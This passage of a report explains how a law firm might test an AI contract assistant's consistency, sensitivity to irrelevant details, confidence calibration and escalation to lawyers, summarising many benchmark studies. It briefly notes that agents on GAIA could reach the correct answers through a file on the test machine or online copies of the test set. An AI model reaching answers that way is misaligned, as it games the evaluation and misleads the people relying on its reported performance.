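|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of the mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency of their order | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency of cost and effort | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when users reword the task | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
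| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |

A system gets an outcome consistency of about 0.85 if nearly a quarter of its tasks split four to one and the rest are unanimous, which leaves a lot of uncertainty for a client whose agreement is in that quarter. The least accurate agent got 16.7% of tasks right but scored 0.80 for consistency, while one that got 66.5% right scored 0.69. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. All 15 were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them.

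Most of the agents coped well with broken tools, but rewording affected some much more than others. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the paraphrases, since a refund request allows only a few sensible actions however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, several lost a lot. The researchers suggest that an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search, and that the difference then grows with each step.

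Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success, improved most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models, but every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, how well an agent's confidence separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or fell on GAIA. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the best of the 15 reached only 0.75. An agent's stated confidence may therefore roughly match its overall success rate without reliably indicating which cases it gets wrong.

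Recent models also broke fewer rules. In the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and most violations were low to moderate in severity. The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can obscure rare but disastrous failures.

The results depend on the quality of the test material. Almost every agent scored better on predictability and safety on the 26 clean tasks than on the full 50. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The team also found that agents on GAIA could reach the correct answers in a file on the test machine or in online copies of the test set, and blocked these routes for the final version. A firm that tests its own assistant should have a second lawyer check the answer key and should store the key where the assistant can't read it.

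Some of the inconsistency may come from the benchmarks rather than the agents. In τ-bench, another language model plays the customer, and its replies can differ from run to run. GAIA tasks use live web pages. But the researchers warn that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. They also used only one agent program for each benchmark, and other programs might have produced different results. None of the tasks involved reviewing a contract, and 26 is a small number. The newest model in the study, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover Claude Opus 4.8 or the later GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models.

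### Will better models make these tests unnecessary?

Inconsistency might disappear as models improve, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. The tracker's figures partly support this. The four most accurate agents, at 74.6% to 80.0%, have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. This is partly arithmetic, since outcome consistency can't fall below 0.64 at 90% accuracy or below 0.96 at 99%.

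Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months they studied, and hardly at all on GAIA. Two models can also have the same accuracy while one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails on different tasks each time.

That difference still matters at 99%, because the firm can send the risky agreements to a lawyer in advance only if the failures are concentrated in a type of agreement it can recognise. Outcome consistency barely distinguishes the two patterns at this level, but running individual agreements enough times can. As models improve, the outcome consistency score will probably become less useful and the tests will take longer.

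### Repeatability in legal and medical work

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) tested a task close to the firm's. They used DeepSeek V3, a fairly cheap general-purpose model, to extract the legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments, along with the laws and cases the judge cited on each issue. The output varied even with the temperature set to zero and the seed fixed, so they ran the system twice on the same 50 judgments and had a tax-law expert compare the results.

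The first run found 78 issues and the second found 83, with 63 in common. The researchers measured agreement with an F1 score, which here is twice the number of shared items divided by the total from both runs, or 126 / 161 = 78.3%. Two human experts who worked independently on 20 of the judgments scored 88.1% against each other. The gap was much wider for citations, where the runs scored 73.2% and the experts 97.1%. On seven of the 63 shared issues, the two runs had no citation in common.

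The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The experts had written detailed guidelines together and listed citations for identically worded issues, whereas the model's two runs sometimes worded an issue differently. The researchers also compared the runs before a filter removed invented citations, which differ from run to run. The gap on issues could be partly chance, because the experts' score is based on only 20 judgments and is uncertain by about nine points either way. These problems are unlikely to explain the 24-point gap on citations.

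The two runs agreed with each other about as well as the model agreed with the experts. If the researchers had run the system only once, they might have mistaken all its disagreement with the experts for a fixed weakness of the model, when much of it was random. A firm that compares two products on one run each can make the same mistake and buy the one that scored higher by chance.

Human experts aren't always as steady as these two. The insurance underwriters described earlier differed by a median of 55% on identical cases, but they were setting prices, which takes more judgement than listing the laws a judge cited. The right comparison for the assistant is the firm's own lawyers on the same task. The firm could give 20 agreements to two lawyers who can't see each other's answers, then compare how often their answers match with how often the answers from two runs of the assistant match.

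More recent figures come from decision models, which choose among stated options and give each a probability instead of writing free text. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues asked 13 decision models 1,273 questions in the style of American medical exams, repeating each question three times per model (*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, 2026). The models chose the same answer all three times on 92.30% to 100% of the questions, with four models at 100%.

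One of the four, Luna Decisions, was also the most accurate of the 13, scoring 89.08% in every run. It gave the same wrong answers to the same 137 questions all three times, so rerunning those questions would not have exposed the errors.

A system can also choose the same answer each time but give it a different probability. TypeSafe's Jev chose the same option in all three runs on 98.11% of questions, but the full set of probabilities was identical on only 44.62%. The average change was only about 0.015, but it would still matter to a hospital that accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.90 and sent the rest to a doctor, because the same answer could get 0.89 on one run and 0.91 on the next.

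The researchers didn't rerun the 15 generative configurations, so the study can't show that decision models are more repeatable than generative ones. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found similar stability when decision models judged which of two responses was better. Five hosted services gave the same verdict on 96% to 100% of 50 repeated requests. Both studies repeated identical inputs, which is the easiest test of consistency.

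### Choosing a remedy

Ordinary code is the most consistent option when a rule can settle the question. If an agreement starts on 1 March 2027 and lasts five years, a program will calculate the same end date every time. Piccioli and colleagues tested a rule-based program that recognises legal citations. When run on the section containing the judge's reasoning, it found 96.1% of the citations that one expert considered relevant and 88.2% of those the other expert did. The language model found 76.6% and 77.9%. The rule-based program also picked up more irrelevant citations and couldn't tell which issue a citation belonged to. Somebody has to write such rules, and they can break on unfamiliar documents. For example, the program that located the reasoning section recognised that section's heading in only 39 of the 50 judgments.

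Code can also check what a model produces. The researchers' filter searched the judgment for each extracted citation. It removed 29 of the 31 invented or invalid citations, but also seven good ones. The assistant could quote the clause that supports each answer, and a program could check that the quotation appears in the agreement.

Structured answers require the model to fill in fixed fields, such as a number of years, instead of writing a paragraph. They take little effort and make runs easier to compare, but they don't ensure that the content is the same. Piccioli and colleagues made their model fill in a fixed template and reran any output that didn't fit it, but the two runs still differed on more than a quarter of the citations.

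A more demanding structure may make answers more consistent. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models Korean-language decision problems about student life. Before deciding, the models had to separate the given facts from their own assumptions and from emotional considerations. Repeated answers became more alike in 29 of 31 comparisons. When the researchers showed newer models their own earlier answer, the rate at which the models reversed it fell from 38.5% to 6.9%. Requiring only a standard data format also made answers look more alike, but this effect came from the shared formatting and vanished when the researchers compared just the contents. The researchers don't claim that the decisions got better, and the method needs a longer prompt and answer each time.

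Decision models suit the sorting of agreements into urgent and routine, since the firm can state the options in advance, but they can't draft the note. They are cheap, with the cheapest in the medical study costing $0.0069 per 1,000 questions, against $0.0524 for the cheapest generative model. They were also less accurate in that study, where the best decision model got 89.08% of the questions right and the best generative configuration got 96.86%. Subramanian found that on long inputs even the strongest decision models trailed GPT-5.6, a generative model, by 10 to 12 points, which may be a problem for firms with 40-page contracts.

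Reproducible computation is worth paying for when a firm needs to rerun a case and get exactly the same output, for instance to investigate a complaint. The firm would also have to keep the original input and the same model, software and type of chip. If it only wants fewer wrong answers, the money is better spent elsewhere.

For the drafting assistant, a sensible order is to move whatever it can into code, put the remaining answers into fixed fields, and then measure how much they still vary. Another option is to run the assistant several times and take the majority answer. A study of contracts in the next section tests this approach. It can correct an occasional error, but if the assistant gets an agreement wrong on all five runs, the majority answer will also be wrong.

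## Testing whether irrelevant details change the answer

Running the same agreement several times shows how much the assistant's answers vary by chance. The firm also has to test whether details that shouldn't matter change the answers, because two agreements with the same legal effect rarely arrive in the same form. One may be a scan and the other a Word file, or one may put the duty of secrecy in clause 3 and the other in clause 11. The requests vary too. One lawyer may ask only about governing law while another sends the whole list of questions, and the answer on governing law should be the same in both cases.

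The firm starts with an agreement and a set of questions about it whose correct answers it knows. It changes one detail that affects neither the facts nor the correct answers, such as the wording of a clause, the order of the clauses, the file format or the other questions in the request. It then runs both versions through the AI system and compares the answers question by question. Comparing only the total number of correct answers would miss a change that corrects one answer and spoils another.

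The firm should also test whether the answer changes when a relevant fact does, because an assistant that answered "five years" to everything would perfectly pass a test that changes only irrelevant details. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, combine the two tests for criminal cases. Their irrelevant changes include the defendant's ethnicity, a paraphrase of the facts and a reference to a statute that doesn't apply. Their relevant changes include whether the defendant acted intentionally or in self-defence. They define invariance as the share of irrelevant changes after which the answer stays the same, and change alignment as the share of relevant changes after which it differs.

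By this definition, a switch from one wrong answer to another counts as a success. GPT-5.2 scored a respectable 0.74 for change alignment but only 0.06 for invariance, so it changed its answers readily whether or not it should have. The invariance test was harsh because it used deliberate attempts to mislead the model, such as instructions to reach a particular verdict. Still, a firm should require the new answer after a relevant change to be correct, not just different.

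### Building the pairs

Suppose the firm's client is the recipient under an agreement, and the question is whether the client must return or destroy documents at the end. The firm could write these versions of the clause:

| Version | Clause | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | When this agreement ends, the Recipient shall return or destroy all Confidential Information. | Yes |
| Irrelevant change | The Recipient shall return all Confidential Information, or destroy it, when this agreement ends. | Yes |
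| Relevant change | When this agreement ends, the Recipient may return or destroy all Confidential Information. | No |

The irrelevant change rearranges the whole sentence, while the relevant one replaces a single word, so how different two versions look does not show whether the answer should change.

A rewording meant to leave the meaning unchanged can easily change it. If the rewording had said "on termination of this agreement", a lawyer might object that termination can mean one party ending the contract early rather than the contract expiring. The client might then have no duty to return anything after it expired, and the assistant would be right to answer differently.

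To catch such mistakes, the firm can give the two versions to different lawyers, without telling them which is the original or what the assistant answered. A lawyer who saw both would spot the edit and might guess its purpose. If the lawyers' answers match, the firm can treat the change as irrelevant. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) applies a similar check to medical triage. Physicians judged the original and altered cases, and the researchers then repeated their analysis on only the cases where the majority recommendation stayed the same. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 percentage points on average, but the models still did substantially worse on the altered versions.

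Relevant changes need checking too. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used AI to produce more than 7,500 flawed contracts. The flaws, which a firm could copy for its own tests, were ambiguous terms, omissions, misused definitions, broken cross-references and contradictory clauses. Three people reviewed a quarter of the changes and confirmed 98.58% of those as meaningful contradictions. But the reviewers were experts in language processing, and the one legal expert assessed only the categories of flaw. A law firm can do better by having its own lawyers check every change.

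A change can also be relevant to one question and irrelevant to another. Replacing English law with New York law changes the answer on governing law but may not affect how long the duty of secrecy lasts. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) deals with this problem when it swaps the legal authority a model must apply. Two authorities can lead to the same outcome, so an unchanged verdict doesn't show that the model ignored the swap. The paper gets a clearer result from pairs whose correct answers differ. The firm should therefore write down the correct answer to every question for every version before running the test.

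### Ten models on confidentiality agreements

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the irrelevant-change test on work very similar to the firm's. They used ContractNLI, a public collection of confidentiality agreements, each paired with the same 17 statements. One statement, for example, is that the recipient may share some of the information with employees. A model must decide whether the contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each statement. Human annotators supplied the correct answers.

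The researchers tested the decision model Jev and nine language models on 17 questions about each of 123 contracts, for a total of 2,091 judgments per model. When they asked for all 17 answers at once, accuracy ranged from 74.2% for Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model, to 83.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jev scored 77.4% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 82.4%.

They then picked one statement from each of 30 contracts and asked about it in four ways:

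- The model saw only that statement.
- The model saw all 17 statements but had to judge only that one.
- The model had to judge all 17, with that one first.
- The model had to judge all 17, with that one last.

Each model gave 12 answers on each of the 30 statements, three for each of the four ways of asking. The contract, the statement and the correct answer were the same for all 12.

When Qwen-3.5-4B was given all 17 statements instead of one, 9 of its 90 answers changed, but it still got 68 right. Four answers went from wrong to right, four went from right to wrong, and one went from one wrong answer to another. Across the ten models, 22 of the 30 comparisons had changes in both directions. But the changes didn't always cancel out. When the statement moved from first to last, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14 answers, 12 of them from right to wrong.

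The additional statements may not have caused Qwen's nine changes. The changes occurred across six statements, and Qwen's answers on all six also varied when the researchers repeated an identical request. Without those repeats, the firm could easily mistake chance variation for sensitivity to an irrelevant detail.

Jev was steadier, with 4, 1 and 0 changed answers in the three comparisons. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, also found that accompanying questions had little effect, with up to 128 unrelated questions moving Jev's average probabilities by less than 0.001. The list of possible answers mattered more. When they added an irrelevant option to a choice between two, Jev's top choice changed on 5% to 6% of banking queries, and on 15% when the new option paraphrased the wrong answer. Some of this may be ordinary variation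 between runs. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option removed the effect, but Jev then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. A firm that sorts agreements with a decision model should settle its labels before testing, and test again if it adds one.

### Consistent correctness

Zhang and colleagues also measured consistent correctness, the number of statements that each model judged correctly all 12 times. It can differ a lot between models with nearly the same accuracy. Jev got 79.4% of the 360 answers right and Qwen-3.5-9B got 79.2%, but Jev was right all 12 times on 23 of the 30 statements and Qwen on only 18. Sonnet had the highest count, 24.

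Twelve answers can vary by chance even if the way of asking has no effect. To check for this, the researchers asked four of the models about each of the 30 statements 12 times in one fixed way, and another 12 times with the four ways mixed. With the ways mixed, each model was consistently correct on one or two fewer statements, a difference too small to rule out chance.

With fixed requests, Sonnet gave the same answer all 12 times on 29 statements, and five of those answers were wrong. With varied requests, it did so on only 23 statements, and one of those answers was wrong. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 82.5% to 85.3%. Repeating identical requests had made four of its errors look settled, so a firm that tests only this way could mistake a doubtful answer for a settled one.

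Finally, the researchers took one statement from each of the remaining 93 contracts and asked the same four models about it three times in each of the four ways.

| Model | Accuracy | Same answer all 12 times | Of these, right | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 75.3% | 84 of 93 | 67 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 77 of 93 | 66 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.0% | 72 of 93 | 64 | 8 |
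| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 76 of 93 | 70 | 6 |

Jev most often gave the same answer every time, but it also had the most repeated errors. When its 12 answers agreed, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 92% for Sonnet. For example, one contract restricted how the recipient could use the information but, according to the annotators, didn't address whether the recipient gained any rights to it. Jev answered all 12 times that the contract contradicted a statement about those rights.

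A model can give consistent answers without being accurate, which is another reason to report agreement and correctness separately. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tests whether a decision model's answers to related questions fit together, for instance whether the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to one. It includes a dummy model that gives every option the same probability, whatever the question. The dummy scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, higher than all 21 real models (56.5 to 83.9), but its accuracy was 39.8%, no better than chance.

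Even accuracy doesn't show which errors a model makes. On the full set of 2,091 judgments, Jev recognised 77% of contradictions and Sonnet only 55%. Sonnet was better at recognising when a contract didn't mention something (80% against 67%). A firm whose main worry is a clause that conflicts with its playbook might reasonably prefer Jev, despite its lower overall score. Jev was also about 50 times cheaper per contract.

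### How far the comparison can be trusted

With 30 statements, each one is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Sonnet's lead of 24 to 23 over Jev means very little. When the researchers repeated the test with identical requests about nine days later, Sonnet fell from 24 to 22 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 21 to 23, which put Gemini ahead of Sonnet.

The 93 additional contracts reduce the uncertainty only somewhat. To estimate it, the researchers drew 5,000 random samples from the contracts, allowing repeats, and recalculated the differences each time. Sonnet led Jev in consistent correctness by 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 14.0, so Jev could well be better on this measure. Jev's lead in repeating its answers could also be due to chance. The evidence that Sonnet is more accurate is stronger, as it led by 9.4 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 17.7.

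These intervals narrow with the square root of the number of contracts. If the true difference in consistent correctness is about three points, a test would need roughly ten times as many contracts to establish it, and more repeats on the same contracts wouldn't help.

There are other reasons for caution. ContractNLI has been public since 2021, so some models may have seen its answers in training. The researchers didn't measure how consistently lawyers do the same task, and some of the annotators' readings may be debatable. They tested Jev 1.13.0, but *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) already uses version 1.14.0. A firm would get more from the study by repeating it with its own agreements and the versions it plans to use than by treating it as a ranking of products.

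### When majority voting helps

If a system's answers vary, the firm can run it three times and take the answer that at least two runs share. Suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of answering correctly on every agreement, and its runs are independent. The chance that at least two of three runs are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%, so voting would remove almost half of the errors.

But voting can't correct an answer that the assistant gets wrong every time, and it can make errors more likely on a question the assistant usually gets wrong. If each run has a 40% chance of being correct, voting lowers the chance to 35.2%, because wrong answers usually outnumber correct ones.

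Zhang and colleagues used the answers they had already collected to calculate how three-way voting would have changed accuracy. On the 30 statements, voting with fixed requests changed accuracy by between -0.4 and +0.4 percentage points. With three different ways of asking, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points. On the 93 additional contracts, it rose by 0.4 points for Gemini and fell by 0.6 to 1.0 points for the other three models. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and voting triples the cost.

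Repeated errors explain much of this result. Of Jev's wrong answers on the 93 contracts, 74% came from the 17 statements it got wrong every time. For Sonnet, the figure was 42%. The other statements offered little to gain either. Only a third of Jev's answers were right on the nine statements where they varied, so a majority was more likely to be wrong than right. Sonnet was right about half the time on the 17 statements where it didn't give the same valid answer every time.

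Voting is therefore worth paying for if the system is usually right on the questions where its answers vary. A firm can check this from the test runs it already has, as the researchers did. Voting among different models might correct errors that one model always repeats. On the statement about rights, for example, the other three models answered correctly every time, apart from one request that failed. The study didn't test this kind of voting, which wouldn't correct errors that the models share.

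### Training a model to be consistent

Another approach is to train the model to give the same information however a user words the question. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta tried this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025). They used real questions about jobs and investments, each in a male and a female version. For example, one question was which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI, and its two versions ended with "I am a boy" and "I am a girl".

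In their training method, the model writes several answers to both the male and female versions, and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Answers score higher when they have high Shannon entropy, which measures how varied the symbols in a text are, and when entropy differs little between the two versions. The researchers tre
 entropy as a rough measure of how much information an answer contains.

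The gaps shrank after training. On job questions, average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. On investment questions, the gap fell from 0.21 to 0.03. But neither original gap was statistically significant (*p* = 0.07 and 0.16), so the training may have removed a difference that was mostly due to chance. Of the 51 individual questions, three showed a significant gap before training and two afterwards, and chance alone would produce two or three.

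Entropy is also a poor measure of whether two answers agree. "The client must compensate the supplier" and "The supplier must compensate the client" contain the same words, so they have the same entropy but give opposite advice. A firm that wanted to train for consistency would need to score the content of the answers, not their entropy.

The goal is also open to objection, because some differences between users should change the answer. Prabhune and colleagues accept this, and mention medical advice that depends on a patient's age or pregnancy. They want consistency only where the questions are equivalent and nothing material differs. Even their example about colleges is debatable, because some scholarships are open only to women. At the law firm, it matters whether the client is giving or receiving the confidential information, so a model trained to write the same note for both could give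 one of them bad advice.

Training on relevant changes may avoid this problem. *MedGuideX* (2026) trains a model on medical cases in which changing a patient's details changes the recommended action, then tests it on 100 new cases, each with one edit that should change the recommendation and one that shouldn't. The model improved most where the recommendation had to change, but it also got better at recognising when the original one still applied. However, it chose the right action only 68.3% of the time, and another AI model wrote both the test cases and the correct answers.

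## Deciding which cases go to a person

Even with majority voting or extra training, the assistant will make some mistakes. Escalation means passing a case to a person instead of letting the assistant finish it. It depends on the second part of predictability, knowing in advance which answers are likely to be wrong.

Suppose the assistant processes 1,000 agreements and gets 100 of them wrong, and a lawyer has time to check 200. If the firm picks the 200 at random, they will contain about 20 of the errors, leaving about 80 among the 800 unchecked agreements, an error rate of about 10%. If the firm can pick out riskier agreements, so that the 200 contain 70 of the errors, only 30 remain and the error rate among the unchecked agreements falls to 3.75%.

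These figures assume that the lawyer corrects every error. A lawyer who catches four in five, as in the earlier drafting example, would miss 14 of the 70, and 44 of the 1,000 agreements would still be wrong. The 3.75% error rate is also too high for some uses. Even if only a tenth of those errors were serious, the rate of serious errors would be nearly four times the 0.1% limit for unattended approval.

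### Measuring confidence

To find the riskier agreements, the firm needs a score for each answer, such as a confidence between 0 and 1. It can test that score in several ways:

- Calibration error compares confidence with actual success. The firm sorts its *N* test answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups. In each group of *n* answers, it takes the difference between the average confidence and the share that were right, ignoring the sign. The calibration error is the sum of (*n* / *N*) × difference over all groups.
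- Discrimination is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. Researchers usually call it AUROC. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.
- The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.

The table compares three assistants that each get 90 agreements out of 100 right.

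| Assistant | Confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 on every agreement | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.99 on the 90 right, 0.80 on the 10 wrong | 0.089 | 1.00 | 0.064 |
| C | 1.00 on 80 right, 0.50 on the other 20, of which half are right | 0 | 0.94 | 0.050 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting, because every agreement has the same score. Assistant B is badly overconfident about its errors, yet the firm could catch all ten by sending every agreement scored below 0.99 to a lawyer. The firm could also correct B's scores by relabelling them to match the test results, but relabelling wouldn't help with A. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) explains that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves discrimination the same, so good discrimination is no evidence of calibration. The Brier score reflects both calibration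 and discrimination. A and C are equally well calibrated, so C's lower Brier score comes entirely from separating right answers from wrong ones.

Good discrimination can't make up for low accuracy. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which tested models on rare diseases, Qwen-32B had a discrimination of 0.90. But it got so few cases right that if a hospital accepted only the tenth of its answers with the highest confidence, at most 43% of them could be correct. Frontier models got 15.8% to 22.4% of the cases right, which was enough that all of the accepted answers could be correct.

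### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest source of a confidence estimate is the model itself, which the firm can ask to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. This costs little, but the ratings are often too high. The rare-disease models were badly overconfident, and their discrimination, meaning how well their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, ranged from near chance to 0.90 for Qwen. The agents in the Princeton study were also overconfident on the airline tasks. Still, models have some ability to recognise their own errors. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), four reasoning models could decline questions they had already attempted. On all four sets of questions, each model declined more often where its earlier answer was wrong.

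When the system chooses from a fixed list, it can use the model's probability for each option, although some models don't provide these probabilities. In the medical exam study described earlier, Freyer and colleagues found that the probabilities from 13 decision models had a discrimination of 0.766 to 0.901 and Brier scores of 0.071 to 0.178. Probabilities are harder to use for free text, because a low probability for a word in the assistant's note may only mean that another word would have done as well.

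A firm can also run the assistant several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. *Mind the Gap* (2025) collected ten answers to each clinical question, with the options in a different order each time, and measured how much their meanings differed. Ten answers cost ten times as much as one, and the method, like majority voting, misses errors that the assistant repeats on every run.

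A separate checking model may catch some of those repeated errors, as long as it doesn't make the same ones. In a test on legal citations, described below, adding such a model halved the number of wrong answers.

Finally, the firm can write rules that send unusual agreements to a lawyer however confident the assistant is, such as those with illegible pages, foreign law or a template the firm has never tested. These rules can't catch problems that nobody anticipated, but they are easy for lawyers to understand and the firm can apply them before the assistant starts. Simple signals can work about as well as elaborate ones. In a test on 200 cases, *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) found a discrimination of 0.851 for GPT-5.5 used directly and 0.783 when the same model fed a more complex scoring system. Word counts fed into that system scored 0.831, and the differences between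 this score and the two GPT-5.5 scores could be due to chance.

The best source depends on the task. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared methods of estimating confidence and found an average calibration error of 0.202 for the worst and 0.089 for one of the better ones. On questions about companies' financial reports, calibration was moderate and varied a lot between methods. On medical exam questions, the scores from nearly all the methods had little relation to accuracy.

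Irrelevant details can also change a model's confidence. *Calibrated?* (2026) added patients' sexual orientation or religion to medical questions where neither mattered. The confidence scores of one medical model, OpenBioLLM-70B, became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, by up to 3.7 points out of 100, while GPT-5.1's improved. The firm should therefore compare confidence scores as well as answers when it runs the paired tests from the previous section.

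### When none of the answers is right

An assistant should also pass a case to a person when the material doesn't contain the answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 questions based on US court opinions. Each question gives a passage that cites an earlier case and asks which of five holdings, or legal conclusions, the court cited that case for. Demir added the option "none of these" and, in 1,670 questions, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

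When the correct holding was missing, the six generative models picked one of the others on 37.8% to 85.6% of questions, and the four decision models did so on 30.1% to 60.8%. Jev had the lowest rate, but it also chose "none of these" on 26.2% of the questions where the correct holding was present, compared with under 8% for every generative model. A lawyer using Jev would see fewer wrong citations but do more unnecessary checking.

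Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the generative models, gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of questions when used alone. Demir then accepted its answer only if a decision model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, chose the same option. Wrong citations fell to 9.4%, and the second model added only about 1% to the cost. But the share of questions that went to a person even though the correct holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

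The generative models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and most were small and cheap, so stronger ones might abstain more reliably. Demir also tested only one kind of missing authority. In practice, a listed case may no longer be good law because a later court overruled it.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with difficult factual questions on law, health, business and other fields. The models get no documents or search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including partly correct answers and refusals.

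In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that when GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 59% of the time. The rate for GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

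The 59% rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. The same calculation works for the two Gemini models.

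| Model | Right, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | slightly over half |

Fable's hallucination rate is about five times Carbon's, but the gap is much smaller among the answers users receive. Excluding partly correct answers, about 13% of Fable's answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's. Fable also answered far more questions correctly. A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates at 8%, and a model that never answered would have a rate of 0%.

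The rate also depends on the settings. Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Rates from before and after October may not be comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions that month and removed those that had become too easy.

For the law firm, the figures are most relevant if a lawyer asks the assistant a legal question that it must answer from memory, such as whether a certain country's courts enforce unlimited duties of secrecy. They are little help in estimating how often it misreads an agreement it has been given, or in judging whether it is more confident in its correct readings than in its wrong ones.

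### Choosing the threshold

Once the firm has a usable confidence score, it has to decide how low the score must be before a lawyer checks the agreement. Suppose a check costs £100 of a lawyer's time and an uncorrected error costs £2,000 on average. A check is worth its cost if the chance of an error is above 5%, because 5% of £2,000 is £100. If the scores are well calibrated, the firm should send a lawyer every agreement that scores below 0.95. If the lawyer catches only four errors in five, the break-even chance rises to 6.25%.

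When the system's confidence isn't well calibrated, the firm can find the threshold from test results. It ranks the 1,000 agreements by confidence, lowest first, and calculates the total cost for different numbers of checks, again assuming that the lawyer corrects every error.

| Agreements checked | Errors among them | Cost of checks | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | £0 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
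| 200 | 70 | £20,000 | £60,000 | £80,000 |
| 400 | 88 | £40,000 | £24,000 | £64,000 |
| 600 | 94 | £60,000 | £12,000 | £72,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | £100,000 | £0 | £100,000 |

Checking 400 agreements has the lowest total cost of these options. Finding the 18 errors in the second 200 checks (9%) saves more than those checks cost, but finding the six in the third 200 (3%) doesn't. With 400 checks, 2% of the 600 unchecked agreements would still be wrong. If the firm's written standard allows less than that, the firm has to check more agreements, even though the total cost goes up.

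Which cases should go to a person depends heavily on how harmful an error is assumed to be, which is hard to estimate. Demir knew of no measurement for legal research and tried several values. When a wrong citation was assumed to be as bad as an unnecessary check, a decision model alone did nearly as well as any combination. When it was assumed to be ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. The firm may also want separate thresholds for different questions, since a mistake about how long secrecy lasts usually does more harm than one about the notice address.

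A threshold that works for one model can fail for another. Freyer and colleagues looked at answers with a probability of at least 0.90. Jev gave 877 such answers, about 69% of its total, and 1.71% of them were wrong. Of Solar Decide Flash's answers at or above the same threshold, 12.77% were wrong. The firm should choose its threshold on one set of test agreements and measure the results on another, because the threshold that performs best on any one set does so partly by luck. Demir chose the threshold on 30% of the questions and measured the results on the other 70%.

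### How well professionals catch the errors

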